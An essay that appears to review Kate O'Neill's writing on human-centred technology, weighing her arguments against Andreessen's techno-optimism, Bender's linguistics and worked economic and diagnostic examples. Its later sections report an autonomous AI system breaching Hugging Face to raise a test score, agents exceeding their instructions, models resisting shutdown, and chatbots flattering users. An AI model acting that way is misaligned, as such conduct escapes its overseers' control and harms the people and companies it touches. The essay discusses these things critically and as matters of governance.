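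O'Neill herself gives a reason for doubt in the article on X, where she warns that momentum can carry a technology forward even when the evidence is against it. In the interview, however, momentum made replacing a tool easy. Both can happen, depending on how closely a company has tied itself to the tool. A company can drop a monthly subscription far more easily than a custom system that every department uses.

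Waiting also has a value of its own when better information is on the way. Economists call this option value: what it is worth to be able to decide later, knowing more. Suppose a company has an even chance of picking the right system today and will know for certain in six months. Having the right one during those months would be worth $120,000. If a wrong choice loses $50,000, then adopting now beats waiting by

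0.5 × $120,000 − 0.5 × $50,000 = $35,000.

If a wrong choice loses $200,000, adopting now is $40,000 worse than waiting. The two options are equal when the loss is $120,000.

With the $50,000 loss, adopting now is the better bet, even though a company that picks the wrong system ends up worse off than one that waited. So O'Neill could drop her claim about wrong choices and keep much of her advice.

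She was also comparing the company with one "stuck in inertia", which has no date for deciding and may learn nothing from the delay. A company that waits on purpose is a much tougher comparison. The decision deadlines that O'Neill recommends in her article on the continuum would help a company move from inertia to deliberate waiting. But waiting cannot provide some kinds of information. A company often has to give its staff a tool to learn whether they will use it. A small trial with an easy exit can provide that information and leave the larger decision open.

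### When business goals and human needs conflict

O'Neill's case for human-friendly technology depends on an overlap between business goals and human needs, which she thinks technology should amplify. She starts from the fact that people mostly encounter new technology through businesses, which, she said in Pondering AI's *Humanity at Scale with Kate O'Neill*, create "the majority of human experiences". Companies will always ask how to make a profit but are less likely to ask what purpose a new product serves, so someone has to raise that question. She told What If? So What? that people at one of her former employers joked they could sell pizzas out of the back door if they only wanted to make money.

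In *Navigating AI's Impact on Leadership and Human-Centric Innovation*, a February 2025 What's the BUZZ? interview, host Andreas Welsch asked how leaders can stop productivity from pushing people aside when AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, work around the clock and take no sick days. O'Neill answered that profit and efficiency are the easiest things to focus on because every market signal rewards them. But over time, she said, companies also have to deal with morale, staff retention, trust, brand reputation and whether customers come back after a bad experience.

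This reply treats many conflicts between profit and people as choices between profit now and profit later. It is persuasive when the people harmed can recognise the harm and leave, but much weaker when they have no other supplier, never find out what went wrong or were never customers, as with a woman in one of Grok's fake pictures who may never have had an account on X.

Even when customers leave, the company may still gain financially. Suppose that each month the assistant saves $50,000 in wages, while the 100 people harmed at the support desk each take away $300 of business. The firm loses $30,000 in business, leaving a net gain of $20,000. Unless the damage to its reputation costs more than that, the argument from trust supports the launch.

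O'Neill appeals to morality as well as self-interest. She asks what leaders owe to vulnerable people, a question that applies whether or not those people spend money. She also said on the podcast What If? So What? that "customer" is only one role in a person's life, so a company should consider effects beyond the sale. These are better grounds than self-interest for protecting people whom the market ignores, but they also mean that a manager will sometimes have to accept lower profits.

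According to the summary from Experiencing Data, O'Neill uses proxy metrics for human-friendliness, figures that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. The signals she listed for Welsch could work this way, since a company can track staff turnover, survey morale and trust, and count returning customers. A board will understand these figures because they affect profits, but they can mislead. Staff may stay because jobs are scarce, and customers may return because the nearest competitor is an hour away. At Amazon Go, sales and repeat visits could both rise while shoppers helped each other less. A company would need to count some harms directly, including those that cost it nothing.

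The support desk would then have to combine the figures. O'Neill told the SuperCreativity Podcast that each team at Netflix had its own measure, which fed into one that the whole department or company cared about. The desk could build a similar measure from waiting times and harmful answers, but it would first have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Andreessen's case for speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that caution about technology does enormous damage. He starts from the belief that "everything good is downstream of growth". Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries' populations are falling and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. It lets people produce more with less, which lowers prices and raises wages. Andreessen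 cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its economic value and the rest goes to society. On this view, profit already serves the public, and markets work even if the people in them are not well intentioned.

He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that it could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so any slowing of it "will cost lives". He calls those deaths "a form of murder". His main historical example is civilian nuclear power. He blames its limited use on the Precautionary Principle, broadly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

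Andreessen is right that waiting can cause harm that companies easily overlook. A customer who receives bad advice can complain, but a patient who dies because a hospital bought a better diagnostic system two years late will probably never be counted. Managers also tend to get more blame for a failed launch than for one that never happened. O'Neill partly agrees. She thinks people are instinctively cautious, and according to the notes from Black Podcasting, she wants leaders to give a decision's possible benefits as much attention as its possible failures.

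But the claim about "any" slowing is too strong. Delaying a medical system that gives dangerous advice can save lives, if its makers use the time to fix it. Nordhaus's figure is an average, so it cannot show that a particular product does more good than harm, or that the people the product hurts share in the benefits.

O'Neill names Andreessen in the book as someone with different ideas, and she used AI to anticipate his objections. In TWiT's *From Silicon Valley Bubbles to Strategic Optimism*, she placed him inside a Silicon Valley bubble whose members lose touch with how much change other people can handle. That might explain why he would be wrong, but it doesn't show that he is, because the truth of his claims about growth and nuclear power doesn't depend on where he lives.

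The examples of Grok and Amazon Go are a better reply to Andreessen. He trusts the market to discipline companies, since a seller who loses buyers must improve or close, but buyers can be happy with a product that harms someone else. O'Neill therefore wants leaders to look for where profit and human needs overlap instead of assuming that competition will produce that overlap.

They also disagree about goals. Andreessen says a "demoralization campaign" against technology has gone by names including "tech ethics", "risk management" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. O'Neill told What's the BUZZ? that AI should help meet those goals, and comparing harms before a launch is a kind of risk management. Yet she likes technology. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* says most reasonable people like technology in general, and on that ground accuses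 Andreessen of "fighting a strawman".

In practice, Andreessen and O'Neill differ over what to do when nobody knows how large the harms will be. Andreessen's principles favour launching the support assistant and letting customers leave if they dislike it. Under the approach in O'Neill's later article, the supplier must show before launch that it can protect users. Andreessen's approach makes sense for mistakes that a refund can put right, but it is much harder to defend when the harm is permanent, because customers can punish the firm only after someone has suffered.

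## What the book says about generative AI

In the introduction, O'Neill writes that generative AI has encroached on skills that "once looked uniquely and safely human" and made companies' competitive advantages "tauntingly reproducible by the masses". A translation agency, for example, used to sell a skill its clients lacked. Now a client can get a passable translation of a contract in a minute, and the agency has to sell something else, such as a lawyer's guarantee of the wording.

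O'Neill's guide adds that technology scales up whatever people put into it. In her slides *If You Build It With Data, They Will Come*, she applies this idea to society by adapting a remark by Bill Gates. Gates said that automation magnifies whatever efficiency or inefficiency an operation already has. In O'Neill's version, it magnifies whatever fairness or injustice a society already has.

The claims about copying and amplifying don't fit together easily. If AI only amplified what people put into it, a skilled advertising agency would pull further ahead of a poor one, but the gap narrows if anyone can copy the skilled agency's work. Both could happen at once, because AI might even out the ability to make a decent advertisement while helping each agency spread its message, honest or not, much further. The idea of amplification is therefore more useful for predicting how a company's aims will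 affect other people than how the company will fare against competitors.

### Strategy, augmentation and managers

O'Neill told TWiT that "What's your AI strategy?" is the wrong question. A company should already have a strategy, and AI may or may not help carry it out. She takes clients through their brand, culture, customer experience, data and technology, in that order.

This order stops a company from buying software and then looking for a use for it. It works less well for the translation agency, whose strategy has to change because of AI. If the agency settles its brand and culture before it considers the technology, it could spend months refining a service that few people still want. The agency would do better to start with the outside trends that O'Neill adds in the last step of her insights-foresights model.

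On What's the BUZZ?, O'Neill compared AI to an encyclopedia and said its promise lies in augmenting human intelligence. In *Agentic AI*, a KO Insights article she wrote after the book, she gives Walmart's inventory system as an example. The system predicts demand from past sales, weather forecasts and local events. An augmented-reality display then shows staff which items need attention, and they decide what to do. O'Neill credits the system with fewer empty shelves and less surplus stock but gives no figures.

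Augmenting people is harder to separate from replacing them than the Walmart example suggests. O'Neill points to the cosmetics chain Sephora, where a virtual try-on tool helps beauty advisers while, she writes, similar systems eliminate jobs in warehouses and call centres. Even a single tool can do both. If it lets six people in an office do the work of ten, it augments six and replaces four, unless the office finds more work.

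O'Neill also told What's the BUZZ? that managers need retraining to lead mixed teams of people and machines. Factories have combined the two for a century and a half, she said, but business schools never taught today's leaders how to run such teams, and companies usually aim retraining at junior staff. She gave the example of managers wondering whether to judge programmers by the number of lines they write, when the best solution is often shorter. AI makes that mistake worse because it can generate thousands of unnecessary lines in minutes.

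She most wants managers to learn to be clear about what they expect and how each person's work contributes to the whole. The notes for AI-Curious apply this to software by describing a prompt as delegation, in which the user specifies the constraints and what a good result would be. They also mention that retraining fails when staff don't believe they have a future at the company.

### The argument from meaning

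O'Neill's case for leaving the important decisions to people rests on meaning. She raised the idea in interviews about the book and developed it in *We Cannot Leave Meaning Up to Machines* (O'Neill, 2025), a TEDx talk she gave nine months after publication. As PPC Land's *Why AI firms profit when you think the chatbot cares* reports the talk, her argument comes to this:

1. Meaning is a human capacity. People create it through lived experience and express it through language.
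2. Language models work by probability. They produce statistically likely words and have no connection to what those words mean.
3. People must therefore decide what matters.

O'Neill told the SuperCreativity Podcast that "meaning" ranges from what a word communicates to why people exist, and that at every level it concerns what matters. But a person can understand something without caring about it, as a call-centre worker might with a complaint. The argument works only if its first premise is about caring. Humans may not be the only ones who care, since a dog that pines for its owner seems to. O'Neill, who has an interest in animal rights, could easily accept this, because her conclusion requires only that machines can't care.

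The book's introduction also gives a reason to be wary of that boundary: if skills that looked uniquely human turned out not to be, meaning might not be uniquely human either. The interviewer Keen raised a similar doubt in *What Makes Us Human?*, where he cited Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* and suggested that machines may soon extract meaning from the world better than people do. This objection is serious if meaning is a matter of interpretation, but weaker if meaning involves caring, because a machine could explain a funeral speech better than any of the mourners without caring about the person who died.

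The linguist Emily Bender defends something close to the second premise in Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024). A language joins forms, such as written words, to meanings, but a language model captures only how the forms are distributed in text. Transcription software, for example, uses such a model to pick whichever of several similar-sounding phrases best resembles its training text. Bender thinks people see understanding in a chatbot's output because they automatically interpret language by imagining the mind behind it. They then have to remind themselves that there is no mind there. O'Neill makes the same point using the example of grief. A model can connect the word with loss and sorrow and produce comforting sentences without ever having lost anybody.

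O'Neill also borrows a principle from information theory, that the more predictable a statement is, the less information it contains. "This is my cat" conveys less than "this is my razor claw demon of destruction." In the mathematical theory, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a message with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. This measures surprise, not meaning. A long string of random letters is extremely improbable but means nothing. A model can also produce unlikely phrases if a user asks for them. The principle may explain why generated text is often dull, but it doesn't show that models lack meaning.

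Someone can reject the second premise and still agree that models work by probability. Predicting the next move in the record of a chess game is much easier for a system that keeps track of the pieces, so predicting text well may likewise require some internal representation of what the words are about. Developers train models to complete tasks correctly as well as to imitate text. Human thought depends on cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, which can also be described without reference to meaning. Some philosophers go further and accept computational functionalism, which PPC Land describes as the hypothesis that experience arises from a system's causal structure, whatever the system is made of. On that view, a machine could in principle have experiences.

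A system that reliably uses words to deal with the things they name has some connection to their meaning, at least in the everyday sense, even if, as Bender's side can reply, doing a task well doesn't prove understanding. That counts against O'Neill's wording that models have "no connection" to what words mean. It counts much less against her claim that they have never felt grief, which is closer to what her argument depends on.

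Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a third premise, that only someone capable of meaning should decide what matters. That capacity alone doesn't give anyone the authority to decide. The chief executive of a rival firm has a full human sense of meaning, but nobody would let her choose the company's goals. People have a say because they will live with the results or must answer for them. These are better grounds for O'Neill's conclusion than the ones she gives, and they would still hold if a machine were found to understand language.

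### A hospital's 95 per cent

O'Neill tests AI recommendations in three steps: "unname" the thing by asking what lies beneath the language, imagine what it is like in real life, and connect it to what matters. In the talk, she described a hospital chief executive considering a multimillion-dollar diagnostic system. A language model's response to the executive had described the system as offering "enhanced clinical decision support" with 95 per cent accuracy. O'Neill asked what such support would be like for a doctor or patient. She concluded that the system could find patterns and suggest diagnoses but could not detect the worry in a patient's eyes or tell a teenager's "I'm fine" from an elderly person's.

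Her first step would be more useful if she also applied it to the number. Suppose 100 patients in 10,000 have a disease, and the system correctly identifies 95 per cent of those who have it and 95 per cent of those who don't. It flags 95 of the sick patients but also 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about one flagged patient in six is ill. The executive needs to know this before deciding how doctors should use the result, whether or not the machine understands anything.

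The claim about worried eyes, by contrast, depends on what a particular product can do. Engineers could add a camera and test whether the system recognises distress. If it did, O'Neill's division of labour between machine and doctor would have to change, but the hospital would still have the same duty to its patients.

O'Neill separated capability from responsibility more clearly in May 2026, when she wrote that "consciousness is not the threshold for responsibility." She thinks the debate about conscious machines distracts people from present harms, and that AI companies benefit when users treat chatbots as people. Her claim about responsibility doesn't depend on the argument from meaning. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes and an employer for many mistakes made by staff, though only the staff are conscious.

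The principle rules out blaming the software but doesn't settle which people to blame. Bender wants the developer to be responsible for the output, so that OpenAI would be liable if ChatGPT produced libel or dangerous medical information. PPC Land takes O'Neill to mean that the company deploying the system is responsible. If the diagnostic system misses a tumour, the developer may have overstated its accuracy, the hospital may have used it on the wrong patients, and the doctor may have ignored an obvious symptom. Before buying the system, a hospital should settle in its contract who is responsible for each of these failures.

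### Arguing with a simulated Andreessen

O'Neill used generative AI to look for weaknesses in the book. She told the SuperCreativity Podcast that she asked it to pretend to be Marc Andreessen and push back on what she had just written. She could guess at his objections herself, but expected a tool trained on many of his writings to guess better. She then either strengthened the passage or decided to "just not care".

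This fits O'Neill's view of what AI is for. A system that works by probability is suited to predicting what a well-documented person would probably say, and she decided herself which objections mattered. She also has AI search her notes for themes she has missed. The search might show that she keeps returning to entropy, which she then reads about herself.

The exercise has an obvious weakness as a test of the book. O'Neill didn't mention comparing the simulated objections with any from Andreessen or from a reader who shares his views. Chatbots also tend to flatter their users, a problem listed among the topics in the notes for AI-Curious. O'Neill called the exercise a "strawman", which usually means a weak version of an opponent's case, and that is what an author most needs to avoid here. The method is an easy way to find objections before publication, but an author who relies on it alone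 chooses the critic and also decides whether the book has answered the objections.

### Agents that act by themselves

In the book's introduction, O'Neill discusses generative AI but not agents, which she turned to in later articles. KO Insights' *What Is Agentic AI?* defines agentic AI as any system that "makes at least one decision without direct human involvement", which would include an ordinary spam filter. O'Neill's contrast between outputs and outcomes is more useful. A generative tool stops after writing a marketing plan, while an agent given a business goal makes a plan, monitors the results and changes tactics. In *Agentic AI*, she imagines an agent that finds three clashes in its user's calendar, rearranges the day, writes to the people affected and orders tea.

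By late 2026, agents finish long tasks alone, which makes O'Neill's advice on delegation more important. A person who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can immediately ask again, but a vague instruction to an agent may lead to hours of wasted or harmful work. Her account of Walmart, in which the system suggests and people decide, is harder to apply to agents. If an agent takes 400 actions overnight and a manager spends two minutes on each, the review takes more than 13 hours. The manager has to choose which actions, such as payments and deletions, need approval in advance, and check only a sample of the rest.

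Some agents also exceed their instructions. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), an AI system acting autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced his company to pause its model training.

*Agentic AI* includes four questions that suit such a case: which actions the system may take, when a human must review them, how the company will notice if the system drifts from its intended behaviour, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. The company also needs to enforce its written answer to the first question. If it forbids an agent to enter other firms' systems, it needs to restrict the agent's network access and passwords too, because the agent may break the rule to get a higher score. Clear instructions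 help less when a system pursues the right goal by means nobody wanted than when it has misunderstood the goal.

### Jobs that nobody loses

O'Neill told What's the BUZZ? that jobs will keep changing, as they have for decades, and that under capitalism, people won't get to sit on the beach while AI agents do the work. She expects individuals to keep learning, companies to retrain their teams and governments to help people who lose their jobs. She cited Nevada and Nebraska, where people can go to a library, look up vacancies and take courses in the skills those jobs require.

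Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, is similarly hopeful. Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* summarises his argument that judgment and context will be hard to automate for some time, so companies will employ many people alongside AI agents. But Levie sells software to such companies, and his argument applies best to people who already have the judgment and context.

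Studies give mixed evidence on whether AI is taking jobs from young workers, but O'Neill's advice has a gap either way. She asks leaders whether a tool enhances people's abilities or replaces them, and elsewhere suggests moving affected staff to other work. In both cases she assumes that the affected people already work for the company. A firm that gives its junior tasks to AI agents and stops hiring graduates may never dismiss anyone. Its employees could all truthfully say that AI had improved their jobs, while the graduates it would otherwise have hired were still looking for work.

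Through-line thinking suits this problem better. A law firm that hires no trainees this year will have fewer experienced lawyers in ten years, and Levie expects their judgment to stay valuable. The firm could count the junior posts it fills each year and decide which tasks to keep for beginners even though an agent could do them more cheaply. This would cost money now, and competitors might hire away the lawyers the firm trained.

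### Alignment, catastrophe and O'Neill's later writing

The breach at Hugging Face was a failure of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The publicly available parts of the book don't establish whether O'Neill discusses alignment or catastrophic risk. The published introduction and chapter titles mention neither. The publisher's description promises a discussion of "the existential crisis that many feel on the topic of AI", but this could mean distress about purpose or work rather than fear of extinction.

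After the book came out, O'Neill addressed catastrophic risk in KO Insights' *UN Calls for AI Red Lines in Global Governance* (September 2025). She called bias and disclosure "speed bumps" and placed existential threats at the "cliff edge". Her examples included autonomous weapons, systems that could copy themselves and models that resist commands to shut down. She wrote that these models "possess no real understanding of their output" but still considered their resistance a serious matter. The argument from meaning may give people a reason not to hand their decisions to a machine, but a machine without understanding can still be dangerous.

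O'Neill's contempt for longtermism, which she called "malarkey" on TWiT, is compatible with this concern because the danger may be near. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced models at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that human extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Even someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to take that warning seriously.

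Much of O'Neill's recent writing is about more immediate problems. In KO Insights' *Google AI World Model*, from May 2025, she imagines an assistant that by 6:47 a.m. has read its user's email, calendar and biometric data and chosen a new route to work. In later posts on the KO Insights blog, she discusses the backlash against an AI-generated Christmas advertisement for McDonald's in the Netherlands and a disagreement over whether a viral video was real.

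O'Neill gives her most detailed advice on setting limits in KO Insights' *The Anthropic Test*, written after Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted to put Anthropic's AI to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. O'Neill advises every organisation to choose three to five uses it will never support, explain why, write the limits into contracts and products, and rehearse what it would do if a powerful customer objected.

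This advice applies to agents as well as chatbots, since a limit in the product's design doesn't depend on someone reading each answer. But O'Neill also reports that OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had declined. By refusing, a company can avoid taking part in a use it objects to, but preventing that use would take a law or an agreement among suppliers.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. O'Neill responded with a post titled "AI warnings deserve attention. So do the incentives behind them." Incentives are a good reason to check a warning, but they are weak evidence of whether it is true. They can also conflict, since a slowdown might protect a leading company from its rivals but would also delay the products it hopes to sell.
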